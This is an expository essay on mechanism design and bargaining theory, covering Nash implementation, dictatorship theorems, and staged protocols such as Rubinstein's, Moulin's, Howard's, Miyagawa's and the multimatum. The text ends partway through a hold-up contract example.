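Hurwicz and Schmeidler showed in 1978 that if there are two agents and any pair of strict rankings is possible, every weakly Pareto optimal rule that is Nash implementable is dictatorial. Maskin proved a similar theorem.

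The proof below adapts the steps of Maskin's proof, which Echenique and Núñez (2026) restate in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*. An agent can *reach* an outcome against a given message from the other agent if one of her own messages would produce that outcome.

1. *Whatever messages the agents send, at least one of them can reach x, for any outcome x.* Suppose neither can, and the messages produce y. In the state where both rank x first and y second, neither agent can do better than y, so the messages are an equilibrium. But both prefer x to y, so a weakly Pareto optimal rule does not pick y there.
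2. *One agent can reach x against every message.* If agent 1 cannot reach x against some message from agent 2, then by step 1 agent 2 can reach x whatever agent 1 sends.
3. *That agent has a message that forces x.* Suppose it is agent 1, and take a state where she ranks x first and agent 2 ranks it last. Some equilibrium exists, and its outcome must be x, because agent 1 could reach x. Agent 2 would prefer anything else, so against agent 1's equilibrium message she must be unable to reach anything else. That message therefore produces x whatever agent 2 sends.
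4. *One agent can force every outcome.* If agent 1 could force x and agent 2 could force a different outcome y, the two forcing messages together would have to produce both. So one agent can force everything, and she gets her favourite in every equilibrium.

The theorem covers mechanisms of any size, including integer games. It also covers rules that pick several outcomes, which escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

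With three agents, step 2 fails. In a game of Maskin's, agent 1 names agent 2 or agent 3 as king, and the king chooses the outcome. The king can always reach x, but agent 1 decides who is king, so neither agent 2 nor agent 3 can reach x against every combination of the others' messages. This game fully implements the rule that picks the favourites of agents 2 and 3, which is weakly Pareto optimal and not dictatorial.

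### Outcomes on a line

The proof assumes that two agents might rank any outcome x first and any other outcome y second. This is unreasonable if the outcomes are points on a line, such as temperatures, and preferences are continuous. Someone whose favourite temperature is 20 degrees will not rank 25 second, because she likes 20.1 better.

Echenique and Núñez prove that the conclusion still holds on a line if the mechanism is also continuous, so such a mechanism can implement only dictatorial Pareto optimal rules. Continuity roughly means that a small change in a message changes the outcome only slightly. The set of outcomes that an agent can reach is then closed, so if she cannot reach 20, she cannot reach anything within some small distance of it. The proof uses preferences with a narrow peak at 20 and a gentle slope up to 25 everywhere else. The best outcome outside the peak is then 25,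 and the rest of the argument is much the same as before.

Such preferences are odd, since a person with them prefers 25 to 21. The theorem does not apply if the designer knows that preferences are single-peaked.

Even with single-peaked preferences, though, some reasonable rules are not Nash implementable. Echenique and Núñez score an outcome for each of two agents by the fraction of all outcomes that she likes no better, and they call an outcome a *compromise* if it maximises the lower of the two scores. Suppose the outcomes run from 0 to 1 and each agent wants to be as close as possible to her ideal point. If the ideal points are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If agent 2's ideal point then moves from 1 to 1/2, the old compromise becomes her favourite outcome and does not fall in agent 1's ranking, so a monotonic rule would still choose it. But the new compromise is 1/3, where both scores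 are 2/3, so the rule is not monotonic and therefore not Nash implementable.

### Altruistic agents

Savva and colleagues test whether social choice rules are easier to implement when two agents care about each other. They use *Berge equilibrium*, in which each agent's opponents jointly do the best they can for her, given her own message. With two agents, this is Nash equilibrium with the roles exchanged, because each agent chooses the message the other would have chosen for herself. The same rules are therefore implementable under both equilibria, and the dictatorship theorem still applies.

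In larger groups, altruism makes the problem worse. Savva and colleagues prove that, with any number of agents and all strict rankings possible, every weakly Pareto optimal rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial. The king-maker rule illustrates the difficulty. Suppose three agents have these rankings:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | a | b |
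| Second | c | b | c |
| Worst | b | c | a |

The rule picks a and b. If a mechanism implemented it, some equilibrium would produce b, agent 1's worst outcome. In that equilibrium, the other agents' messages give agent 1 the best outcome possible given her own message, so her message must lead to b whatever the others send. Another equilibrium would produce a, agent 3's worst outcome, and by the same reasoning agent 3's message there must always lead to a. If agent 1 sent her message from the first equilibrium and agent 3 sent hers from the second, the outcome would have to be both b and a, so no mechanism can implement the rule.

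A Berge agent ignores her own interests when she chooses her message. Few negotiators do this, so we can infer little from the theorem about people who are merely generous. The theorem has a useful exception when everyone agrees on the worst outcome. In a marriage market where nobody wants to stay single, for example, a designer can fully implement the set of stable matchings, because the mechanism can fall back on an outcome that nobody wants whenever the agents' messages conflict.

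### Waste in place of a third agent

Throwing the cake away is also the outcome that both agents like least. Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, uses this outcome to remove the special difficulty of having two agents. Each agent wants the whole cake, so they never share a favourite outcome, and the first step of the dictatorship proof does not apply.

A designer who can throw the cake away does not need to know which agent lied, because she can punish both. In a version of Maskin's mechanism that uses this punishment, each agent reports a state and an outcome that the rule picks in that state. An agent may also object by naming another outcome and a positive number.

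- **Agreement.** If the reports match and nobody objects, the agreed outcome is carried out.
- **One objection.** If the reports match and one agent objects, she gets the outcome she names, as long as she likes it no better than the agreed one *in the reported state*. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
- **Two objections.** If both object, the one with the higher number gets the whole cake, and agent 1 wins ties.
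- **Conflict.** If the reports differ and at most one agent objects, the cake is thrown away.

Suppose the rule always gives both agents something. Conflict is then never an equilibrium, since an agent could copy the other's report without objecting and get some cake. Two objections are not an equilibrium either, because the loser could name a higher number. If only one agent objects, the other agent could also object and win the whole cake, so in equilibrium the other agent must already have all of it. But then the objector has nothing and would gain by withdrawing the objection.

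Only unchallenged agreements remain as possible equilibria, and monotonicity ensures that someone will object to a false agreement if the rule does not pick its outcome. For rules that always give both agents something, monotonicity is therefore necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. Vartiainen derives the same result from a theorem of Moore and Repullo.

The mechanism works only if the agents believe that the cake will be thrown away when their reports conflict. If they could recover it afterwards, they would have less reason to avoid conflicting reports.

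### A risk-averse agent breaks monotonicity

Allowing waste does not help implement the Nash solution, because the solution is not monotonic. In Vartiainen's example, each agent's utility at first equals their share of the cake, and the Nash solution gives each agent half. Then agent 2 becomes risk-averse, with utility √a. (Vartiainen writes √(a/2), which describes the same preferences.) The solution now gives agent 1 two thirds and agent 2 one third.

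Making agent 2 risk-averse moves no outcome above the equal split in either agent's ranking. Agent 1's preferences are unchanged. At first, agent 2 likes half the cake at least as much as any lottery that gives her an average share of half or less. She still does once she is risk-averse, because a risk-averse person never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain. A monotonic rule would therefore still pick the equal split.

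The change makes agent 2 like the equal split more compared with gambles, yet the Nash solution reduces her share by a sixth of the cake. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces it by less, but fails for the same reason. So does any single-valued solution that gives an agent a smaller share when she becomes more risk-averse.

Lotteries are needed here because, without them, every agent would rank her possible shares the same way in every state, and no mechanism could distinguish between the states.

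Howard found a simpler violation in 1992, with three outcomes and no change in anyone's attitude to half a cake. Haake and Trockel (2007) discuss it in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*:

| Outcome | Utilities in θ | Product | Utilities in θ′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| V | 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.75 and 2 | 1.5 |

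The Nash solution switches from S to V, although S remains agent 1's favourite and agent 2's second choice.

Trockel proposed avoiding this problem by changing what counts as an outcome. The agents choose between plans, each of which specifies an agreement for every state. One plan is "always S" and another is "S in θ and V in θ′". Both lead to S in θ, so the agents are indifferent between them there. In θ′, agent 2 strictly prefers the plan that leads to V, which is the preference reversal that monotonicity requires.

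This works for any Pareto efficient solution. Suppose the rule picks all plans that give the same utilities as the solution in the current state. If a plan matches the solution in one state but not in another, then in the second state someone is worse off under the plan than under the solution, because the solution is efficient. She was indifferent between the two in the first state, so her preferences have changed in the way Maskin monotonicity requires. Haake and Trockel prove that such a rule is Nash implementable with three or more players.

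A plan such as "S in θ and V in θ′" is difficult to carry out because someone has to know whether the state is θ or θ′, which the designer did not know to begin with. The proposal therefore seems more useful for connecting the Nash program with implementation theory than as a protocol for real negotiations.

### The smallest rule that works

Vartiainen then asks which efficient and symmetric rules a designer *can* implement. He calls a rule symmetric if, whenever the set of possible utility pairs is symmetric, the rule includes an outcome that gives both agents the same utility. As before, a rule that picks an outcome must also pick every other outcome that gives the same utilities.

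Suppose again that agent 1's utility is her share and agent 2's is the square root of her own share. Any Pareto optimal, symmetric and Nash implementable rule must then pick at least two divisions.

The equal split is one of them. Symmetry and efficiency require the rule to pick it when each agent's utility equals that agent's share, and it does not fall in either agent's ranking when agent 2 becomes risk-averse.

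The rule must also pick the Nash solution, which gives agent 1 2/3 of the cake and agent 2 1/3. If we rescale the utilities to 1.5a₁ and √(3a₂), this division gives each agent a utility of 1, and no division gives them more than 2 in total. Suppose that in another state agent 1 values shares above 2/3 more highly, and agent 2 values shares above 1/3 more highly, by just enough that their utilities add up to exactly 2 whenever they divide the whole cake. The possible utilities are then symmetric, so the rule must pick the division that gives each agent 1. Returning to the actual state lowers the utility of some larger shares and leaves the utility of this division unchanged. No outcome rises above this division in either agent's ranking, so by monotonicity the rule still picks it.

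A single-valued rule cannot pick both, so no single-valued bargaining solution is Pareto optimal, symmetric and Nash implementable. The second argument applies in every state, so any Pareto optimal, symmetric and implementable rule must contain the Nash solution, even though the Nash solution is not implementable by itself.

Vartiainen also identifies the smallest rule with all three properties. It picks every efficient outcome that both agents like at least as much as a coin toss for the whole cake. In the example, the toss gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5. Agent 1 therefore needs at least half the cake, and agent 2 needs at least a quarter, since √0.25 = 0.5. The rule allows agent 1 any share from 50% to 75%, a range that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If both agents are risk-neutral, the rule allows only the equal division. If both have square-root utility,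 each may get anything from 25% to 75%.

Like the weak Pareto rule, this rule is monotonic. If nothing moves above a chosen outcome in either agent's ranking, that outcome remains efficient and neither agent comes to prefer the coin toss to it.

Such a protocol improves on the demand game, whose equilibria include disagreement and agreements that give one side almost nothing. But the agents must still settle on one of the permitted divisions, and when both are risk-averse, that can be most of the original bargaining problem. The result also assumes that every increasing, continuous utility function is possible, so a designer who can rule some out may be able to do better. Adding more goods does not help if the agents' preferences over bundles are similarly unrestricted.

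### Larger groups and the core

When more than two people bargain, subgroups may be able to achieve something on their own, and solutions usually take this into account. Serrano (1996) states in *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation* that the core is the only major solution of this kind that is Maskin monotonic.

The core is monotonic, at least if a subgroup replaces an outcome only when all its members strictly gain. An outcome can then leave the core only if some subgroup has an alternative that its members all prefer now but did not all prefer before, which requires a preference reversal. The Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what she adds to the groups she could join, is not monotonic.

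The core is often large. When two people share a cake and neither can get any alone, the core contains every division of the whole cake, so it does not determine how much each should get. Serrano concludes that implementing most of the more precise solutions requires refinements of Nash equilibrium, which most papers in the Nash program already use.

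## Offer-and-reply protocols that reach a chosen bargain

Negotiators usually take turns. One makes an offer, and the other accepts it, refuses it or makes a counter-offer. When there are only two agents, a protocol with such stages can implement the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and many others, though no simultaneous protocol can fully implement any of them in Nash equilibrium. The agents must still know each other's preferences, and each must expect the other to reply sensibly at every later stage.

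### Credible replies

In the simplest staged protocol, agent 1 offers a division of the cake and agent 2 accepts or refuses. If he refuses, nobody gets any. Suppose he threatens to refuse anything below 60%. If agent 1 believes him and offers 60%, the result is a Nash equilibrium. But carrying out the threat would hurt agent 2, since even 10% is better than nothing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, because each agent's plan must be optimal at every stage. Agent 2 then accepts any offer, and agent 1 keeps the whole cake.

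This outcome is too one-sided for most purposes, so the protocols below all include some rule that limits the power of the proposer. (People also limit it themselves. In laboratory experiments, as Echenique and Núñez note, subjects tend to refuse unfair offers.)

Protocols played in stages can also implement rules that are not monotonic. When agent 2 becomes risk-averse in Vartiainen's example, his share under the Nash solution falls from a half to a third, although the equal split has not dropped in anyone's ranking. By Maskin's argument, the strategies that led to the equal split are still a Nash equilibrium, but they may no longer be subgame-perfect, because agent 2's ranking of other outcomes has changed. When he was risk-neutral, he preferred a 75% chance of half the cake to a third for certain, and now he prefers the certain third. If a later stage gives him that choice, agent 1 can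 predict his new reply and change her opening move.

### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 protocol, two agents take turns offering a division, one offer per round, until one accepts the other's offer. Agent 1 makes the first offer. Suppose each agent's utility equals their share, but a share that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much, where the *discount factor* d lies between 0 and 1.

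Let M be the largest share that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. These are the same for both agents, because the game ahead looks the same to whoever is proposing. An agent who refuses becomes the next proposer, and that position is worth between dm and dM to him now. He therefore refuses anything below dm and accepts anything above dM, so

M ≤ 1 − dm and m ≥ 1 − dM.

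(A proposer cannot do better by making an offer that will be rejected. The other agent would get at least m in the next round, leaving the proposer at most d(1 − m), which is less than 1 − dm.) The two inequalities together give M ≤ 1 − d + d²M, so M ≤ 1/(1 + d) and m ≥ 1 − d/(1 + d) = 1/(1 + d). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + d). Agent 1 therefore offers d/(1 + d), and agent 2 accepts at once.

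If d is 0.5, agent 1 gets two thirds of the cake. If d is 0.9, she gets 53%, and as d approaches 1 the split approaches half each. The first mover has an advantage only because waiting a round makes the cake worth less.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky connected this game with the Nash solution in 1986. Suppose now that waiting costs nothing, but after each refusal the negotiation breaks down with probability 1 − d and both agents get nothing. Let x be the division that agent 1 offers and y the division that agent 2 offers. Each offer leaves the other agent just willing to accept, so u₂(x) = d·u₂(y) and u₁(y) = d·u₁(x). Therefore

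u₁(x)·u₂(x) = u₁(x)·d·u₂(y) = u₁(y)·u₂(y).

Both offers give the same product of utilities. Along the efficient divisions this product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the peak, which is the Nash solution, lies between the two offers. As d approaches 1, the two offers converge, so the outcome approaches the Nash solution. If agent 1's utility equals her share and agent 2's is the square root of his, the Nash solution gives agent 1 two thirds. For d = 0.9, she gets 70% when she makes the first offer and 63% when agent 2 does. For d = 0.99, she gets 67.0% and 66.3% respectively.

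The protocol never quite reaches the Nash solution, because d must stay below 1. In *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, Duman and Trockel (2016) modified the game so that its equilibrium gives exactly the Nash payoffs. But Serrano (2020) judges in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* that this counts as sound implementation only for very restricted classes of preferences.

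### Bidding for the right to propose

Hervé Moulin limited the proposer's power by making the agents bid for it. His protocol, from *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984), has three steps:

1. Each agent bids a number between 0 and 1, at the same time as the other.
2. The higher bidder, whose bid is p, proposes a division.
3. The other agent accepts it or refuses. If he refuses, he chooses the outcome himself with probability p, and otherwise nobody gets anything.

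A high bid wins the right to propose but makes refusal more attractive to the other agent. Suppose again that agent 1's utility is her share and agent 2's is the square root of his. If agent 1 wins with a bid of 0.5, agent 2 can refuse and get a 50% chance of the whole cake, which he values as much as getting a quarter for sure. She therefore offers him a quarter and keeps 75%. Agent 2 would have done better to bid 0.55, because he could then have offered her 55% and kept 45%.

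This continues until the bids reach 0.618. Whoever wins with that bid, agent 1 gets 61.8% of the cake and agent 2 gets 38.2%. Each values their share as highly as a 61.8% chance of the whole cake. Neither gains by bidding more. If agent 1 bid 0.7, she would have to offer agent 2 49% and would keep only 51%. The result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction of their utility from the whole cake. The protocol reaches it because the agents' bids are such fractions.

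Moulin's protocol assumes that when one agent gets her favourite outcome, the other gets no more than he would from disagreement. Otherwise a proposer might not mind being refused. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, call this assumption standard in work on implementing bargaining solutions. It holds when two people divide a cake, but not when they choose the temperature of a shared office, because one person's favourite may suit the other quite well.

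With three or more agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be wasteful. In an example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 are possible, but the solution gives everyone 0.6 because it only equalises. The *lexicographic maxmin* solution makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, so it gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7.

A natural extension of Moulin's protocol has each agent bid a list of promised utilities, one for each agent, and ranks the lists in the same way. Anyone who refuses the winner's proposal gets everything with the probability that the winner's list promised her. But nobody tests the number the winner lists for herself. In the example, agent 2 can list 1 for herself, 0.6 for agent 1 and 0.65 for agent 3, win the bidding and propose an outcome that gives agent 3 only 0.65. Nobody else can profitably outbid her.

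Goel and Krishnaswamy solve this by having the agents choose between only two options at a time. Every agent names an outcome, and a tree of pairwise choices narrows these outcomes to one. When eight agents play the equilibrium, they make three choices. The full rules are much longer than Moulin's because they must also cover refusals.

### A protocol that leads one agent to maximise the Nash product

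Howard (1992), in *A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium*, gave a protocol that reaches the Nash solution exactly and has a fixed end. For two agents, its rules come to this:

1. Agent 1 names a division y.
2. Agent 2 names a division x and a probability p.
3. With probability 1 − p, the negotiation ends and nobody gets anything.
4. Otherwise, agent 1 chooses between x and a lottery that gives y with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p.

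Agent 1 chooses x if u₁(x) is at least p·u₁(y). Agent 2 wants p to be as large as possible, because the negotiation is then less likely to end in nothing, so he sets p = u₁(x)/u₁(y), unless that is more than 1. His expected utility is p·u₂(x), which equals u₁(x)·u₂(x)/u₁(y). He cannot change y, so he chooses the x that maximises the Nash product, u₁(x)·u₂(x), even though it is not part of the rules.

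Agent 1 foresees this when she names y. With the same utilities as before:

| Share agent 1 names for herself | Share agent 2 offers her | Probability p | Agent 1's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 67% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| 100% | 67% | 67% | 44% |

If agent 1 asks for less than her share in the Nash solution, agent 2 gives her just what she asked for. If she asks for more, he offers the Nash solution anyway, and the excess only raises the risk of breakdown. Her best opening is therefore to propose the Nash solution, which he accepts without adding any risk.

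The table also shows agent 2's ranking reversing. If he were risk-neutral, he would answer a demand for two thirds by offering agent 1 half the cake with p = 75%, which would give agent 2 a 75% chance of the other half. Once he is risk-averse, he prefers the certain third he gets by accepting, so agent 1 can safely demand more.

Howard's protocol requires that the agents be able to agree on lotteries and believe that the negotiation will end when the draw goes against them. It does not require that one agent's favourite outcome leave the other with nothing.

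### One protocol for many solutions

Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, designed a single protocol that a designer can adapt to a whole family of solutions. Scale each agent's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and their favourite outcome is worth 1. The family contains every solution that maximises some function W of these two utilities, provided that W is continuous, rises when both utilities rise, and never values a mixture of two utility pairs below the worse of them. The Nash solution maximises the product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution the minimum. The *relative utilitarian* solution maximises the sum. The protocol has four stages:

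1. Agent 1 announces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each agent, that add up to at least 1.
2. Agent 2 agrees to these numbers or replaces them with another pair that has the same value of W. If he agrees, he moves next. Otherwise agent 1 does.
3. The agent who moves next either quits or proposes an outcome. If she quits, she gets any outcome she likes with a probability equal to her own number, and otherwise the result is disagreement.
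4. The other agent accepts the proposal or refuses it. If he refuses, he gets any outcome he likes with a probability equal to *his* number, and otherwise the result is disagreement.

Suppose W is the product, and the utilities are the same as before. The highest product any division gives is 0.385, at the Nash solution, where agent 1's utility is 0.667 and agent 2's is 0.577. If agent 1 greedily announces 0.9 for itself and 0.6 for agent 2, the product is 0.54, which no division can deliver. Agent 2 then agrees, moves next, and quits with a 60% chance of the whole cake, leaving agent 1 with nothing.

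If she announces a low pair, such as 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.3. Agent 2 can then choose among many feasible pairs with that product, and he picks one that is good for him, about 0.38 for her and 0.79 for himself, which leaves her with 38% of the cake. She therefore does best to announce the highest feasible product. Only the Nash solution has that product, so agent 2 has nothing better to choose. If the designer replaces the product with the minimum, the same rules lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

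Miyagawa assumes that disagreement is the worst outcome for both agents and that each agent's favourite outcome leaves the other no better off than disagreement. He also assumes that both agents can gain from some agreement, that they are never both indifferent between two outcomes, and that a lottery between two efficient agreements is never efficient. Dividing a cake satisfies these assumptions when both agents are strictly risk-averse, but not when they are risk-neutral. Another weakness, as he notes, is that an agent may have no best move at some stage if the other breaks ties in an unhelpful way.

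### The multimatum

These protocols need lotteries or a costly breakdown. Echenique and Núñez designed one for problems without either, such as two parties choosing a policy from a continuous range. They call it the *multimatum*, because each side offers a set of outcomes instead of a single one:

1. Agent 1 offers a set of outcomes.
2. Agent 2 picks an outcome from the set, which ends the game, or refuses it.
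3. If he refuses, he must offer a set *at least as large* as hers.
4. Agent 1 picks an outcome from his set, and the game ends.

Without the rule about size, agent 2 could refuse every offer and reply with a set that contains only his favourite. The rule lets a generous first offer restrict the sets he can reply with.

The protocol fully implements the compromise rule, which maximizes the lower of the two agents' scores. In the earlier example, the outcomes run from 0 to 1, and the ideal points are 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1 offers only the outcomes from 0 to 0.4, agent 2 can refuse and offer those from 0.6 to 1, and agent 1 must then pick 0.6. If agent 1 offers everything from 0 to 0.5, agent 2 can get no better than 0.5 by refusing, so he picks 0.5 from her set. This is the compromise, and it gives both agents a score of 1/2.

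Now suppose agent 2's ideal point moves to 1/2. A monotonic rule would still pick 1/2, but the compromise moves to 1/3, and the protocol still reaches it. Agent 2 now dislikes the outcomes near 1, so agent 1 can add them to her offer without making herself worse off. She offers the outcomes from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, a set of size 2/3. If he refuses, his own set must also have size 2/3, and his best offer is everything from 1/3 to 1, from which she picks 1/3. He therefore does no worse by picking 1/3 from her set.

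Agent 1 gains because agent 2's ranking of outcomes such as 1/3 and 0.9 changes. Monotonicity depends only on how 1/2 ranks against other outcomes, and for agent 2 that ranking has only improved.

Echenique and Núñez prove the result for continuous preferences with thin indifference curves, meaning that any set of outcomes an agent ranks equally is negligibly small. They also assume that each agent prefers some nearby outcome to the compromise. This last assumption fails if, for example, the compromise is one end of the line and agent 1 prefers it to everything nearby but likes the opposite end even more.

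The compromise also depends heavily on how the designer chooses to measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez show that almost any efficient outcome is the compromise under some measure, as long as neither agent ranks it first. Even an obvious measure, such as area, can have odd effects. Suppose two people choose a site for a shared facility in a rectangular town, and one of them lives on its edge. The locations within a given distance of her home form a half-disc, while for the other person they form a full disc. The compromise makes these two areas equal, so it puts the facility about 1.4 times as far from her as from him. The result is efficient, but she could reasonably object to being disadvantaged for living on the edge of town.

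### Vetoes and shortlists

When the list of outcomes is finite, the compromise rule finds each outcome's worse position in the two agents' rankings and picks the outcome for which that position is best. It selects one or two outcomes in every state. In 1993 Anbarci proposed a protocol that reaches a compromise, called voting by alternating offers and vetoes. The agents take turns offering a single outcome, and any outcome the other agent refuses is eliminated. The protocol may need nearly as many rounds as there are outcomes. When the outcomes are numerous and evenly spread over the possible pairs of utilities, the result approaches the *equal-area* solution, which balances the amount of better agreements that each agent gives up.

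In 2022, Barberà and Coelho proposed three quicker games in which the agents draw up shortlists, none taking more than four stages. A single shortlist of fixed length can miss the compromise. Suppose agent 1 ranks five outcomes a, b, c, d, e and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, d, e. The compromise is b, which is second for agent 1 and first for agent 2. If agent 1 had to list three outcomes and agent 2 had to choose one, she would list a, d and e, and he would choose a.

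The multimatum's right of reply prevents this. Agent 2 could refuse her list and offer b, d and e. She would then pick b, his favourite. Whatever she lists, he can get b, either in this way or by picking it from her list. Vetoes are easier for the agents at each step, since they judge only one outcome at a time. But vetoes do not suit a continuous range of outcomes, where striking out one point makes no difference.

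### Relative utilitarian bargaining

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that an arbitrator should not aim for the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose she must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under both solutions, she should toss a coin. But for anyone who maximises expected utility, a coin toss is worth the average of its two results, so it can't be better than both. Peitler considers a case where she can toss the coin only by accepting a risk that the item is destroyed. Under the two solutions, she should accept any risk short of certainty, whereas under the relative utilitarian solution she should accept none and give the item to either person.

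Peitler replies that people who find the toss fairer may value it for other reasons, such as having a public procedure, breaking ties, or protecting against a biased arbitrator. A rational arbitrator can accept all of these. The reply is fair within limits, but real disputes usually involve all three.

When agents divide a cake, the relative utilitarian solution gives a risk-averse agent a smaller share than the other two solutions do. In the running example, it gives 75% of the cake to agent 1 and 25% to agent 2, while the Nash solution gives them 67% and 33%.

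Miyagawa's protocol implements this solution when the agents are strictly risk-averse. If two risk-neutral agents divide a dollar, every efficient division gives the same total utility, so the solution includes all of them. Peitler proves that no protocol, however many stages it has, can fully implement the solution in this case.

The proof uses two equilibria that full implementation requires, one in which agent 1 gets the whole dollar and one in which agent 2 does. In the first, agent 2 gets nothing and cannot gain by deviating, so agent 1's strategy must hold agent 2 to nothing whatever agent 2 does. Likewise, agent 2's strategy in the second must hold agent 1 to nothing. If the agents play these two strategies against each other, both get nothing and neither can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Peitler shows how to adjust the later stages to make it subgame-perfect as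 well. This equilibrium is bad because the solution never wastes the dollar.

He therefore drops the extremes and implements every relative utilitarian outcome in which *all* the agents gain. The agents first make simultaneous proposals. Each proposal names an outcome and gives every agent a positive probability, which amounts to a claim about how much that agent will value the outcome.

- **One proposal.** If all the proposals are identical, the group adopts the outcome.
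- **Two different proposals.** If the claims in both add up to the same total, the result is disagreement. Otherwise the agents vote in turn on the proposal with the higher total, starting with those who made the other one. An agent who refuses chooses any outcome she likes with the probability that the proposal claimed for her, and otherwise the result is disagreement.
- **Three or more.** The proposal with the highest total below n wins, where n is the number of agents.

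Suppose both agents propose an equal split of the dollar and claim 0.5 each. If agent 1 switches to an 80–20 split with claims of 0.8 and 0.3, her claims have the higher total, so agent 2 votes on her proposal. He refuses, because a 30% chance of the dollar is better than 20 cents. If she claims 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the totals are equal and nobody gets anything. If her total is lower, the group votes on the equal split, and she can get no more than 0.5 by refusing it. The equal split is therefore an equilibrium.

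The same argument applies to any other efficient split that leaves both agents something, so the protocol does little to settle how to divide the dollar, the case Peitler most wanted to cover. The agents must also make the same proposal. If one proposes 60–40 and the other 40–60, they get nothing, even if both make honest claims. With three or more different proposals, the agents compete to name the highest total below n, which resembles an integer game because there is always a higher total to name.

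Peitler assumes that every state has an optimal outcome from which everyone gains, and that each agent has a favourite outcome that gives the others no more than they would get from disagreement. The first assumption excludes his own example of the indivisible item, unless the arbitrator can use lotteries.

### When almost any solution works

Vartiainen finds the success of staged protocols "slightly frustrating". He writes that a designer who may use enough stages can implement practically any bargaining solution. If so, we can't judge a solution's merits by whether a protocol implements it.

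Miyagawa's work supports the complaint. Abreu and Sen's condition α is necessary for implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium, but in Miyagawa's bargaining problems every single-valued solution satisfies it, however arbitrary. If two states differ, some agent ranks two lotteries differently in them. The designer can always use outcomes that leave one side with nothing to link those lotteries to the agreement she wants to rule out. Satisfying condition α does not guarantee that a protocol exists, and the exact condition for two agents is still an open question.

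Moore and Repullo (1988) posed the implementation problem for staged mechanisms and gave a sufficient condition for a solution to be implementable by them. When agents divide a good, nearly every solution in Miyagawa's family satisfies this condition, provided that the solution never gives one agent everything. However, their general mechanism requires agents to report each other's entire utility functions.

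Vartiainen's own remedy was to return to simultaneous protocols, and he found the smallest efficient and symmetric rule that a designer can implement with them. The other remedy is to keep the stages but require the protocol to be simple. Serrano sees simplicity as an advantage of the Nash program's mechanisms over the more abstract ones in implementation theory, partly because people could use simple mechanisms in practice.

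Simple protocols are also informative because they do not reach every solution a designer might want. According to Serrano's survey, Fiaccadori found in 2008 that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution when disagreement costs little and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when it costs a lot. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn studied negotiators who can revise their claims, and found that they reach the Nash solution when the rules allow no revisions and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the rules allow all revisions. In a model by Herings and Predtetchinski, the outcome does not approach any known solution. These results link a solution to particular features of a negotiation, which a mechanism that can be tailored to any solution cannot do.

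By this standard, some of the protocols above are more informative than others. Rubinstein's and Howard's rules do not include the Nash product, which emerges from the agents' own calculations. Miyagawa's rules are short, involve no integer game, and have people submit only numbers and outcomes. But his second stage contains the function W that the designer wants to maximise, so the protocol is better evidence that an arbitrator could reach the solution than that negotiators would reach it by themselves. The multimatum falls in between, because its rule about the size of offers is easy to explain but uses the same measure that defines the compromise.

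## Contracts enforced by challenges and fines

A protocol with stages can also enforce a contract whose terms depend on something the parties can see but a court cannot. Suppose a seller will deliver a good worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, depending partly on the seller's effort. They would like the price to equal the value, so that she has a reason to make the good better. Both will know the value on delivery, but neither could prove it to a judge, so a court could not enforce a contract that simply required the buyer to pay it. If they leave the price open and haggle on delivery, the buyer will get part of the gain from her effort, so she will put in less. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

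In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that hold-up helps explain why it matters who owns an asset, since ownership strengthens a party's position when negotiations fail. Maskin and Tirole replied in 1999 that the parties could instead write a multi-stage contract that makes them reveal the value. Their contract builds on a design by Moore and Repullo.

### The announcement, the challenge and the test

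Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, describe a simple version, which they take from Hart and Moore:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller either accepts this, and he pays 10, or challenges it.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller gets the 6 and the fine as well. If he refuses, she also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

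The table shows the payoffs, with the good worth as much to the seller as to the buyer if she wins the toss.

| What happens | Buyer and seller if the good is worth 14 | Buyer and seller if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0 and 14 | −4 and 14 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 4 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Seller challenges, buyer accepts the offer | −1 and 15 | −5 and 15 |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses the offer | −2 and −2 | −4 and −4 |

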